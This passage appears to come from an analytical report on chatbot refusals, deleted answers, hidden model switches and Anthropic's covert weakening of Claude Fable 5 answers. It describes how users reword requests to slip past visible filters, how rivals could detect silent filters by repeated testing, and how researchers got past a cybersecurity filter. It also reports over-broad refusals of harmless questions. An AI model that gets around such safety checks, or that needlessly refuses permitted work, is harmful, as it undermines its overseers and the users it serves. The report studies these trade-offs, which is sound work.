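The refusals people meet today differ from those in these studies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the replies. The models refused in 77 percent of cases. Of the refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, and 23 percent gave no reason. Only 6 percent cited the company's rules, and 1 percent claimed the model lacked the ability.

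OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4 percent. Many newer models offer alternatives instead. Across all 16 models, 55 percent of refusals proposed a different topic or another kind of help, and 39 percent provided alternative content.

Li and colleagues worry that this style sounds morally superior. Giving an ethical reason implies that the request is wrong, while citing policy attributes the refusal to a rule that somebody else made. About 40 percent of refusals related to suicide and self-harm still described the request as wrong in some way, which could add to the shame of someone already in distress. Even expressions of concern can imply a judgment, as when a model answers a question about injuring someone by recommending a mental health professional.

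Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the moral stakes even though they open with an apology. So the decline in apologies may have changed the tone of refusals more than their message.

Li and colleagues analyzed only what the models wrote, so their concerns about users are predictions, and the experiments don't settle whether they are right. Wester and colleagues included a style that stressed the inappropriateness of the request, but participants rated the bare refusal worst. The explained refusals in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues could cite harm, which Li and colleagues would class as an ethical reason, and people preferred them to direct refusals. Pasch's category of ethical refusals includes both bare apologies and moral lectures, so the votes can't show whether people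 dislike the apologies or the lectures more.

The experiments have not compared "this would be harmful" with "our rules don't allow this" as refusals of the same request. Citing the rules might spare the user's feelings but make the company seem arbitrary or self-interested. First-person phrases such as "I won't" complicate the comparison because they may affect whether users see a person behind the refusal.

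### Role-play and the missing second message

None of these studies can show how a refusal affects trust over weeks or months. Zheng and colleagues collected each rating immediately after a single reply. Nahar and colleagues followed people through 18 exchanges, but the session typically lasted less than 17 minutes. Their participants strongly disliked the refusals but still gave the system much the same overall score, so adding up ratings of single replies would be misleading.

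Silent interventions are especially hard to judge from a single rating. A user may be satisfied with a vague answer and later learn from a colleague or another chatbot that it left out the important part. An experiment that ends after the first rating captures the benefit of concealing the intervention but misses any later harm.

Role-play causes a different problem, because participants lose nothing if the chatbot refuses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify whether people stayed in character. Some may have answered as themselves and approved of a refusal that a real criminal would have resented. That would explain why participants assigned a malicious motive were more satisfied with open refusals.

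Reactance theory applies to freedoms that people care about, so role-play is likely to underestimate resistance. It could also underestimate gratitude, because someone in real distress might value a careful refusal much more than a volunteer reading about an invented problem would.

These studies can't measure circumvention, because that requires at least a second message from the user. Participants in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues couldn't respond to a refusal. Pasch excluded longer conversations, about 14 percent of the original dataset, because follow-up messages could include attempts to get around a refusal. This made the votes easier to interpret but removed any such attempts from the data. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues for treating refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over a conversation.

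Satisfaction is also a weak predictor of what a user sends next. A frustrated user might reword the request five times or give up at once. Someone who receives partial compliance may be content and still ask for more detail, without knowing there is a restriction to get around.

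## Answers deleted after the user has seen them

The chatbots in these experiments either answered or refused, but commercial chatbots sometimes write several sentences or even a whole page and then erase it. This happens mostly because a chatbot shows its answer word by word as the model writes it, while a safety classifier may need to read much of the answer before it can classify it.

### Delay or exposure

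Many classifiers are trained to judge complete texts. A company that uses one has to either hold the answer back until the check finishes or show it and perhaps withdraw it later, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference*. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call the time when unsafe text may be on screen an "exposure window."

A company can also check the answer in pieces. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service, describes two options. By default, the system collects a chunk of text, checks it and then releases it. Developers can instead show text immediately while the filter is still checking it, and Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. It advises developers who choose this option to remove text already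 on screen, so visible retraction can be part of the intended design. An older page, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, limited this option to customers with special approval, but now anyone can use it.

Suppose a chatbot writes a 660-word answer at 10 words per second. The offending part runs from word 201 to the end, and each check takes one second. At six characters per word, Microsoft's 1,000 characters are about 167 words.

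| Method | Wait for the first words | Offending words shown | Longest time on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer | 67 seconds | 0 | – |
| Check in chunks of 50 words | 6 seconds | 0 | – |
| Show at once, warning up to 1,000 characters late | None | Up to 167 | 17 seconds |
| Show at once, check the finished answer | None | 460 | 47 seconds |

Checking an answer in chunks and showing each one once it passes is a compromise that works only if the classifier can recognize a problem from the text so far. One step in a set of instructions may look harmless until the next one appears. If the classifier found a problem after 200 words, the answer would still break off there, and the company would have to decide whether to leave the harmless words on screen or erase them too.

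Better classifiers can shorten the exposure. Li, Sheng and colleagues built one that did about as well after processing an average of 18 percent of an answer, or about 119 words in this example, as a check of the full answer did. But they found that harmful words were spread fairly evenly through harmful answers, so some would usually be on screen by that point.

Kavumba and colleagues trained their classifier to predict where an answer is heading. In a test, the largest version flagged 92.6 percent of 813 unsafe answers by the end of the sentence that people had labeled unsafe, flagged 2.5 percent late, and missed 4.9 percent. It also flagged 4.5 percent of a set of harmless answers chosen because they resemble unsafe ones. Prediction lets a filter act before anything objectionable appears, which is safer, but the user may see harmless words disappear and have even less idea why.

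Companies have reasons not to hold answers back. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analyzed votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either wrote a new answer or showed the old one all at once. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57 percent of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

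Separately, visitors became 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question each time the wait for a first answer doubled. A company could check a complete answer and then display it gradually, which might avoid the lost votes but not the wait. The old answers on compar:IA appeared within a fraction of a second, so the study can't show how people would judge a block of text that arrives after a minute.

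### What Copilot and DeepSeek users saw

A Reddit user asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot what "gyatt" means. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes*, Copilot explained that the slang term expresses excitement, usually at the sight of a large butt. It then stopped mid-sentence, erased its answer and wrote, "Hmm…let's try a different topic. Sorry about that."

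The explanation seems harmless, so this was probably a false positive, perhaps from a filter for sexual content. The replacement message didn't mention a topic or a rule. 404 Media concluded that Copilot could explain the word but deleted its answer. If Copilot had refused from the start, readers might have assumed that it couldn't explain it.

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in January 2025. In PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025), a user asked it which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. DeepSeek named "Tank Man" and got as far as "during the Tiananmen…" before a message replaced the text: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, saw the same message replace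 several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China.

Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested DeepSeek in English and Chinese for the German broadcaster DW. In English, DeepSeek wrote 662 words on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, 677 on the camps in Xinjiang and 800 on Tibet, and erased each answer within seconds of finishing it. In Chinese, it mostly refused or repeated the government's position from the start, so only English-language users saw what the censorship removed.

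DeepSeek erased a long answer two seconds after completing it, which fits a check of the finished text. It stopped another answer at "Tiananmen", which suggests a check during writing. DeepSeek may have used both kinds of check, or one filter that ran at intervals.

Some evidence suggests that much of the censorship took place outside the model. When Meyer ran a small version of DeepSeek on a laptop, it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The comparison is imperfect because the small versions are other companies' models that DeepSeek trained further. The laptop version also refused to say whether Chinese president Xi Jinping had done anything bad, so some of the censorship probably came from training.

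People also tried to work out the rule behind the deletions. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on Chinese chatbots, describes a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole list vanished at the letters "Liu," the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace Prize. This suggests a banned name, whereas Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* concludes from hundreds of questions about labor rights that DeepSeek blocks certain meanings regardless of wording. A classifier that predicts where an answer is heading could explain both observations, since "Liu" is a strong clue in a list of laureates. Users who watch text disappear can tell that there is a rule and roughly what it covers, but not how it works.

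DeepSeek's message also cited what sounded like a technical limitation, "beyond my current scope," but users could see this was false because they had just read the answer. People on Chatbot Arena penalized technical refusals less than ethical ones, and a company would probably lose that advantage if users had just seen the chatbot do what it says it can't. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* took a screen recording of one deletion as a sign that the app was following Chinese censorship rules, "however sloppily."

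These reports mostly come from journalists and users who were looking for censorship, or who posted about a deletion because it was striking. A less suspicious user might have drawn other conclusions. Someone attached to a chatbot might see the chatbot as a person being silenced, as some users of the role-play service Character.AI have.

### Traces of deleted messages

Social platforms have a longer history of marking where content was removed. For *(In)visible moderation* (2022), Thach, Mayworm and colleagues spent five weeks in 2021 observing a Reddit community for transgender men and two categories of Twitch streams. When a Twitch moderator removes a comment from the live chat, the words "message deleted by a moderator" replace it. Viewers who saw the comment know what it said, but those who arrive later can tell only that there was one. Moderated comments don't appear at all in recordings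 of the stream. On Reddit, a label replaces a removed comment's text and its author's name, and a moderator's reply underneath sometimes reveals what the comment was about.

Thach and colleagues consider visibility less important when a post obviously breaks the rules. The trade-off between accountability and further harm to the targets of abuse is different in a private chat with a chatbot, because there are usually no onlookers to protect and the one person who might misuse the text has already had a chance to read it. A trace of the deleted answer mainly serves as a record of the deletion, which the user might need for an appeal.

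Messaging apps face a similar choice when a sender deletes a message for everyone. WhatsApp leaves a note in its place, while some other apps remove the message without a trace. In a 2018 study at a German university, 63 percent of the 125 participants thought the recipient shouldn't see such a note. But they were answering as senders who might want to take back a message, so their position was closer to the chatbot company's than to the user's. One participant worried that without a trace, a sender could convince the recipient that they had imagined the message.

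### Taking back a false answer or a true one

A chatbot may have a good reason to take something back, which is that it was wrong. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk about things like favorite dishes. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage. They rated Drew on seven-point scales:

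| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections changed beliefs by about the same amount, but people trusted Drew about 0.6 standard deviations more when it corrected itself. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One person who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie.

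Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. That goes a little too far, because they measured trust only at the end and had no comparison group in which Drew made no error. Self-correction did better than the alternatives, but it may still have reduced trust in Drew. Judging by their statistical tests, Sen and Lee analyzed only about 102 people. Drew also acknowledged the mistake only when it corrected itself, so a webpage correction followed by an admission from Drew might have worked just as well.

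In the experiment, Drew added a correction to the conversation without deleting anything. The experiment also doesn't suggest that trust would recover after a chatbot takes back something true. Sen and Lee draw on research that distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. A chatbot that corrects a false claim shows that it can find and fix its errors, and it leaves the user better informed. When a chatbot erases a true answer, the user loses information, and the obvious explanation is that somebody didn't want them to have it. The replacement messages from Copilot and DeepSeek apologized in the chatbot's own voice, as a self-correction might, but they admitted no error and offered no better answer.

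Users often can't tell whether a deleted answer was true. Chatbots make things up, and a company might reasonably withdraw an invented accusation against a politician. If the accusation vanishes and the chatbot changes the subject, some users may take that as confirmation, much as the Twitter user who was suspended over "Pizzagate" saw the suspension as proof of a cover-up. Users would be less likely to do this if the chatbot said "that was wrong, and here is the correct information."

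Dangerous but accurate answers, such as the ignition figures in the fireworks example, are a harder case. Many people would accept the reason for withholding them, but deletion comes too late if the user has already read the important part. The company then faces the same resentment as with any visible block but gets only some of the safety benefit.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of deleting an answer midway. We can't tell from the news reports whether deletion provokes the strong resistance that reactance theory predicts. We also can't tell whether people are bothered by the deletion itself or just by not getting an answer.

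Comparing deletion with an ordinary refusal wouldn't be enough, because people who saw a deleted answer have also read part of it. An experiment would need at least three groups who ask the same harmless question and get the same closing message:

| Group | Sees the first 100 words | Words stay on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | – |
| Interrupted answer | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted answer | Yes | No |

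Comparing the deleted answer with the interrupted one would show the added effect of removing the text, and comparing the interrupted answer with the refusal would show the effect of seeing part of the answer. People in the interrupted group would have longer to read, so the researchers should also test what participants in every group remember.

They could then repeat the comparison with false answers, and with a message that gives the actual reason for the deletion. They would need about 175 people per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Sen and Lee found. Participants would also need a real use for the answer and a chance to reply, which participants in the refusal experiments didn't have.

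## Deployed chatbots: hidden model switches and weakened answers, 2025 and 2026

A company can change which model answers, or how well it answers, while the conversation looks normal. Unlike someone who watches an answer disappear, the user may not know that anything happened. OpenAI switched models this way in ChatGPT in September 2025 and in its coding tool Codex in February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and deliberately weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers.

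### Switches in ChatGPT and Codex

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different model. OpenAI began testing this later that month, but the chat window didn't show each switch. People who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, noticed that some replies had a different tone. A few looked at the technical data behind the page and found another model's name.

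Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that the system chose a model for each message, that the switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI kept the routing. Under the distinction Suchow and colleagues apply to shadowbans, OpenAI was fairly transparent about the process but disclosed the outcome only to users who asked, which someone who has just described a personal crisis probably won't do.

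In the Codex case, OpenAI sent requests that looked like cyber misuse to the older GPT-5.2 because it considered its new GPT-5.3-Codex model capable enough at cyberattacks to need extra safeguards. OpenAI had documented this fallback, but developers at first got no notice in Codex when it happened. Some who thought the model had become worse checked their logs and found GPT-5.2 listed. OpenAI acknowledged that legitimate security work could trigger the switch, let people verify their identity to regain access to the new model, and said it was working on notifications.

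In both cases users lost a model they had chosen and weren't told at the time. Their complaints mix the two grievances, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about secrecy. The effect of secrecy is easier to isolate with Fable 5's hidden safeguard because the same model kept answering.

### What Anthropic hid in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

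The post didn't mention another restriction, on help with building the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. The company has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, copied the original. The restriction covered work such as pretraining pipelines (systems that prepare and feed in data for a model's first stage of training), the software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user."

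The passage listed three ways Anthropic could weaken an answer. It could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behavior. The passage gave no measure of how much worse the answers would be.

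Weakening a model without leaving traces seems to have been difficult. The welfare section of Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) mentions that early prototypes of the weakening caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress. The launched version didn't increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model, but this comparison doesn't show whether an attentive user could have noticed the weakening.

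The hidden safeguard also made one of the launch post's claims misleading. Anthropic wrote that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same in those sessions as Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model. But silently weakened sessions also involved no fallback, so a customer who relied on the post would have concluded that any answer without a notice was at full strength.

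Anthropic gave slightly different accounts of its motive. In the system card, the company worries about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. It adds that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. According to Silicon Canals, a spokesperson later told The Register that the aim was to stop foreign adversaries, and described the scope as data pipelines for frontier-scale models and kernels (low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. These accounts are compatible, but neither would have let a developer work out whether a particular request would get a weakened answer.

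### The reversal

People found the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in writing; nobody seems to have discovered it by noticing bad answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on the day of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash was building on social media within hours.

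Anthropic reversed course the next day. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Understanding AI dates the announcement of the new approach to late Wednesday evening, June 10. The company revised the system card on June 11.

Under the new policy, the apps send a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's programming interface (API) blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason with a category, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

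Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its help page for later models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, still lists frontier language-model development as one of four types of classifier.

Even an announced switch can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes independent testers who used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code logged each switch as a separate event instead of noting it in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been grading.

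### How much traffic was affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison's copy of the original passage and Goldman's article both include this figure, but the revised system card no longer does. Ready describes the same figure as a share of developers.

The share sounds negligible, but Anthropic also expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If all of it came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken

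0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 30 percent

of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude much more than the average customer does. If they sent ten times as much traffic, the share would be 3 percent, which is still a hundred times the overall rate.

Ready's main complaint was that a developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components, so this was a practical worry, even if Anthropic didn't intend to target that kind of work.

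A hypothetical example shows why the doubt is reasonable. Suppose an AI team sends 1,000 requests, the safeguard weakens 30 of the answers enough to make them poor, and 10 percent of the other 970 are poor for ordinary reasons. The team gets 127 poor answers, and the safeguard caused 30 of them, or about 24 percent. That share is too large to ignore, but an ordinary mistake is still the more likely cause of any single poor answer.

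### How often the visible filters triggered

Anthropic defended the secrecy by pointing to false positives, so the record of its visible filters is relevant. The company and independent testers measured how often Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 or refused:

| What was tested | Share that triggered a filter |
|---|---|
| Users' sessions at launch | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% |
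| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% |
| Trials of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test | 20.9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |

The figures for sessions and Terminal-Bench come from Anthropic, and the others from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Benchmarks contain far more advanced science and technical work than ordinary conversations do, and this explains much of the gap between the first row and the rest.

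None of these is a false positive rate, because nobody checked which flagged requests were harmless. The same article reports another result that is closer to one. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18 percent. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56 percent. So on nearly 38 percent of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Most of the refusals probably prevented no harm, because these were exam questions that Anthropic allowed Opus 4.8 to answer.

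How much a fallback costs the user depends on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Fable 5 scored 80 percent and Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent, so the safeguards made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench the scores were 84.3 and 88 percent. If the whole gap came from the trials that fell back, the average loss in those trials was

(88 − 84.3) ÷ 0.209 ≈ 18 percentage points.

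This estimate is rough because a gap of 3.7 points over 445 trials could be partly due to chance. But it suggests that a fallback can be a serious loss on a hard task, even if Opus 4.8 answers everyday questions well.

Anthropic had chosen these broad filters deliberately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company later acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

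On August 7 Anthropic reported that a new biology classifier had cut fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Most of the earlier biology fallbacks were therefore unnecessary by its later standard. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same 85 percent figure for biology and medicine at the release of Fable 5.1 in September, so both figures probably refer to the same improvement. Some users could also expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. That number is harder to interpret because Anthropic had made the cybersecurity filter more sensitive in June. If the comparison is with the stricter filter, part of the reduction only reversed the June change.

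There is a little evidence that the filters drove users away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, and his users had already chosen a service that lets them do so.

### Does secrecy allow a narrower filter?

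Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement on X, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company argued that visible safeguards take time to develop because they must withstand probing. It said invisible safeguards can target requests more narrowly, which had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives."

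Probing works because a notice shows users when they have triggered a filter. Someone who wants help with a forbidden training pipeline can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and a narrow filter may let through a version very close to the original. A filter with a wide safety margin forces the person to change the request much more, so the answer may no longer be useful. If users never learn that a filter has triggered, the company can use a narrower margin around the requests it wants to stop.

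Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Of a million requests, suppose that 100 really are attempts to get help with a frontier model. A narrow, silent filter flags 300 requests and is right about 80 of them. A broad, visible filter flags 3,000 and is right about 90. The last row adds a narrow filter that shows a notice, after users have learned to get around it:

| Filter | Flagged | Right | Wrong | Share of flags that are right |
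|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and silent | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| Broad and visible | 3,000 | 90 | 2,910 | 3% |
| Narrow and visible | 260 | 40 | 220 | 15% |

The broad filter stops 10 more of the targeted requests than the silent filter but wrongly flags 2,690 more harmless ones. If these numbers are roughly realistic, Anthropic had a real reason to prefer the silent filter.

But even with the narrow filter, almost three in four flagged requests are harmless. The filter affects 0.03 percent of requests, the same share as Anthropic's estimate, so "very few false positives" would be a fair description relative to all traffic but a poor one for the people whose requests are flagged. Anthropic didn't publish the share of flagged requests that were harmless, so readers can't judge its filter's accuracy from the 0.03 percent figure.

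The two kinds of mistake also affect users differently. A user who sees a fallback can reword the request, accept the weaker answer or try another company's model, while a user who gets a silently weakened answer may act on it without knowing it is weaker. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov similarly argues that users can recover from a visible false positive but can't detect a silent one.

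In the invented example, the broad filter makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the silent one (2,910 ÷ 220), so the silent filter is better for harmless users only if each of its mistakes is less than 13 times as bad. If a visible fallback wastes two minutes, a silent mistake must waste less than about 26 minutes. Bad advice about training a model could easily waste an afternoon. But two minutes is too low an estimate for someone who needs Fable 5's full ability, which the Terminal-Bench result suggests Opus 4.8 can't match.

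Secrecy also protects a filter less well against the people it is meant to stop, because a rival AI company can test the answers. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves a practice problem 80 percent of the time, but only 50 percent when weakened. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference between two wordings of a request, the company would need to try each wording about 40 times. With a visible notice, one attempt might be enough.

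Forty attempts take more work, but that would hardly deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), 40 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $4. An individual researcher would be much less likely to run such a test or even think of it. Repeated testing also risks detection, because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and uses it to look for attacks spread over many requests.

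Anthropic disclosed the policy in its system card but hid the individual interventions. Any competitor then knew to test for weakened answers, so the policy gave less protection than a completely secret one would have, and honest users still couldn't tell whether it affected them. Keeping the whole policy secret would have been worse for those users and, if it leaked, presumably for Anthropic too.

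Events later in June give the company's argument some support. Amazon researchers found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite the visible cybersecurity filter. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality.

Anthropic argued that the technique that got around the visible filter exposed only routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do. It still trained a new, broader classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

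It is less clear that the notice was to blame. The Amazon researchers could tell that their method worked because the model found vulnerabilities, which they could have checked without a notice. The pressure to act quickly also came from the government. A silent filter that failed in the same way might have led to the same response.

Anthropic's choices in other areas also give some reason to doubt the argument. If secrecy had allowed a narrow filter with few drawbacks, biology would have been an obvious place to use it, since the company knew it was blocking huge numbers of harmless biology questions. It used visible fallbacks there instead. One possible reason is that a deliberately weakened answer about a medicine or a lab result could hurt someone. Another is that a partly weakened answer might still help someone trying to make a weapon.

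Speed isn't a very convincing reason either. Anthropic promised to start showing the fallbacks in the same week that it released the model, so a visible version can't have been far from ready. The spokesperson did warn Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic hasn't published the number of flagged requests before and after this change, which would test its argument most directly.

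Anthropic's statement doesn't consider the option in the last row of the table, which is to show a notice, keep the filter narrow, and accept that some people will get around it. In the example, this means missing 40 more of the 100 targeted requests than the silent filter does. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each missed request does. A single miss involving biological weapons might be catastrophic. For general AI development, Anthropic was unsure how serious the risk was, and a competitor who got around the filter would gain some help from one model among several.

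### What people objected to

Critics of Fable 5 had different complaints. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Understanding AI quotes his view that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, similarly argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model for frontier development. He considered the secrecy a serious mistake, but one the company had fixed within 48 hours.

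Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while keeping others from doing the same, which would concentrate power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would hold back the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Notifying users of the restriction does not address either objection. Willison welcomed the reversal but thought it would have been much better to drop the restriction entirely.

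Some people also suspected a commercial motive behind the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. This suspicion changes how people interpret the company's other safeguards, including the visible ones, so a satisfaction rating for a single answer wouldn't capture the harm. Anthropic had already lost some goodwill. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that the company quietly made changes to Claude Code that degraded the tool.

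The laboratory participants who preferred partial compliance to an open refusal were judging an answer, but most critics of Fable 5 hadn't experienced the policy they were judging. People might be satisfied with a weakened answer and still be furious about the policy that produced it.

Anger at losing a model can't explain much of the reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The model was a day old, so few people could have grown attached to it, and the safeguard didn't replace it with another model. The ChatGPT and Codex complaints are harder to interpret. A ChatGPT user who asks to be told about model switches may want GPT-4o back, and a notice wouldn't satisfy them.

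Vocal users don't necessarily represent all users, though. The people whom journalists quoted were mostly AI researchers and policy experts, who had more reason than most to care about a restriction on AI research. Anthropic estimated that the policy would have left well over 99 percent of organizations mostly unaffected, and many of them may never have heard of it. Reactions varied even among prominent commentators. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, focused on how well the model performed rather than on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and so wasn't a neutral observer, praised the release but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy."

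The reversal can't clearly show whether secrecy was the main problem. Anthropic removed the secrecy and kept the restriction, so a lasting drop in complaints or a rise in use would have suggested that it was. But the company suspended the model on June 12, about two days after announcing the change, and didn't restore it until July 1, with a new cybersecurity filter that flagged harmless requests more often. Both the suspension and the filter could have affected complaints and use.

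## Natural experiments and chat logs: whether visible blocks lead to circumvention

Anthropic argued that notices help people probe a filter, but the reaction to Fable 5 can't show how many people would have tried. State censorship provides better evidence, because researchers have measured what people did before and after a block. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. Someone in mainland China who posts on a blocked site has almost certainly circumvented the Firewall.

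### A sudden block and a sudden crisis

On September 29, 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the effects in 2018, using 419,279 posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Their sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 a day afterward, or 53 percent as many.

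Hobbs and Roberts conclude that 53 percent of users stayed on Instagram. The true share may be lower, because people who had received more likes and comments were more likely to stay and probably also posted more often. For example, if 40 of 100 users post every day and the other 60 post every tenth day, 46 people post on an average day. If 24 of the frequent posters and 6 of the occasional ones stay, the daily average falls to 24.6, which is also 53 percent of the earlier figure, even though only 30 of the 100 people stayed.

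Some of those who stayed must already have had a VPN, but many people got one because of the block. An iPhone app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's download ranking within a day. Twitter sign-ups in China jumped by more than 600 percent, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use in Hong Kong, which is outside the Firewall, didn't jump, so the protests alone probably don't explain the increase.

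Almost 80 percent of the accounts the newcomers first followed were about arts, entertainment or sports. But views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also surged, and within a day or two the newcomers were discussing Hong Kong politics about as often as other Twitter users in China. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people get a VPN to keep up a habit and then come across other blocked material.

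The gateway effect differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. The number of Instagram users fell, so the block doesn't seem to have made Instagram more attractive overall, though it may have made some users more determined to stay.

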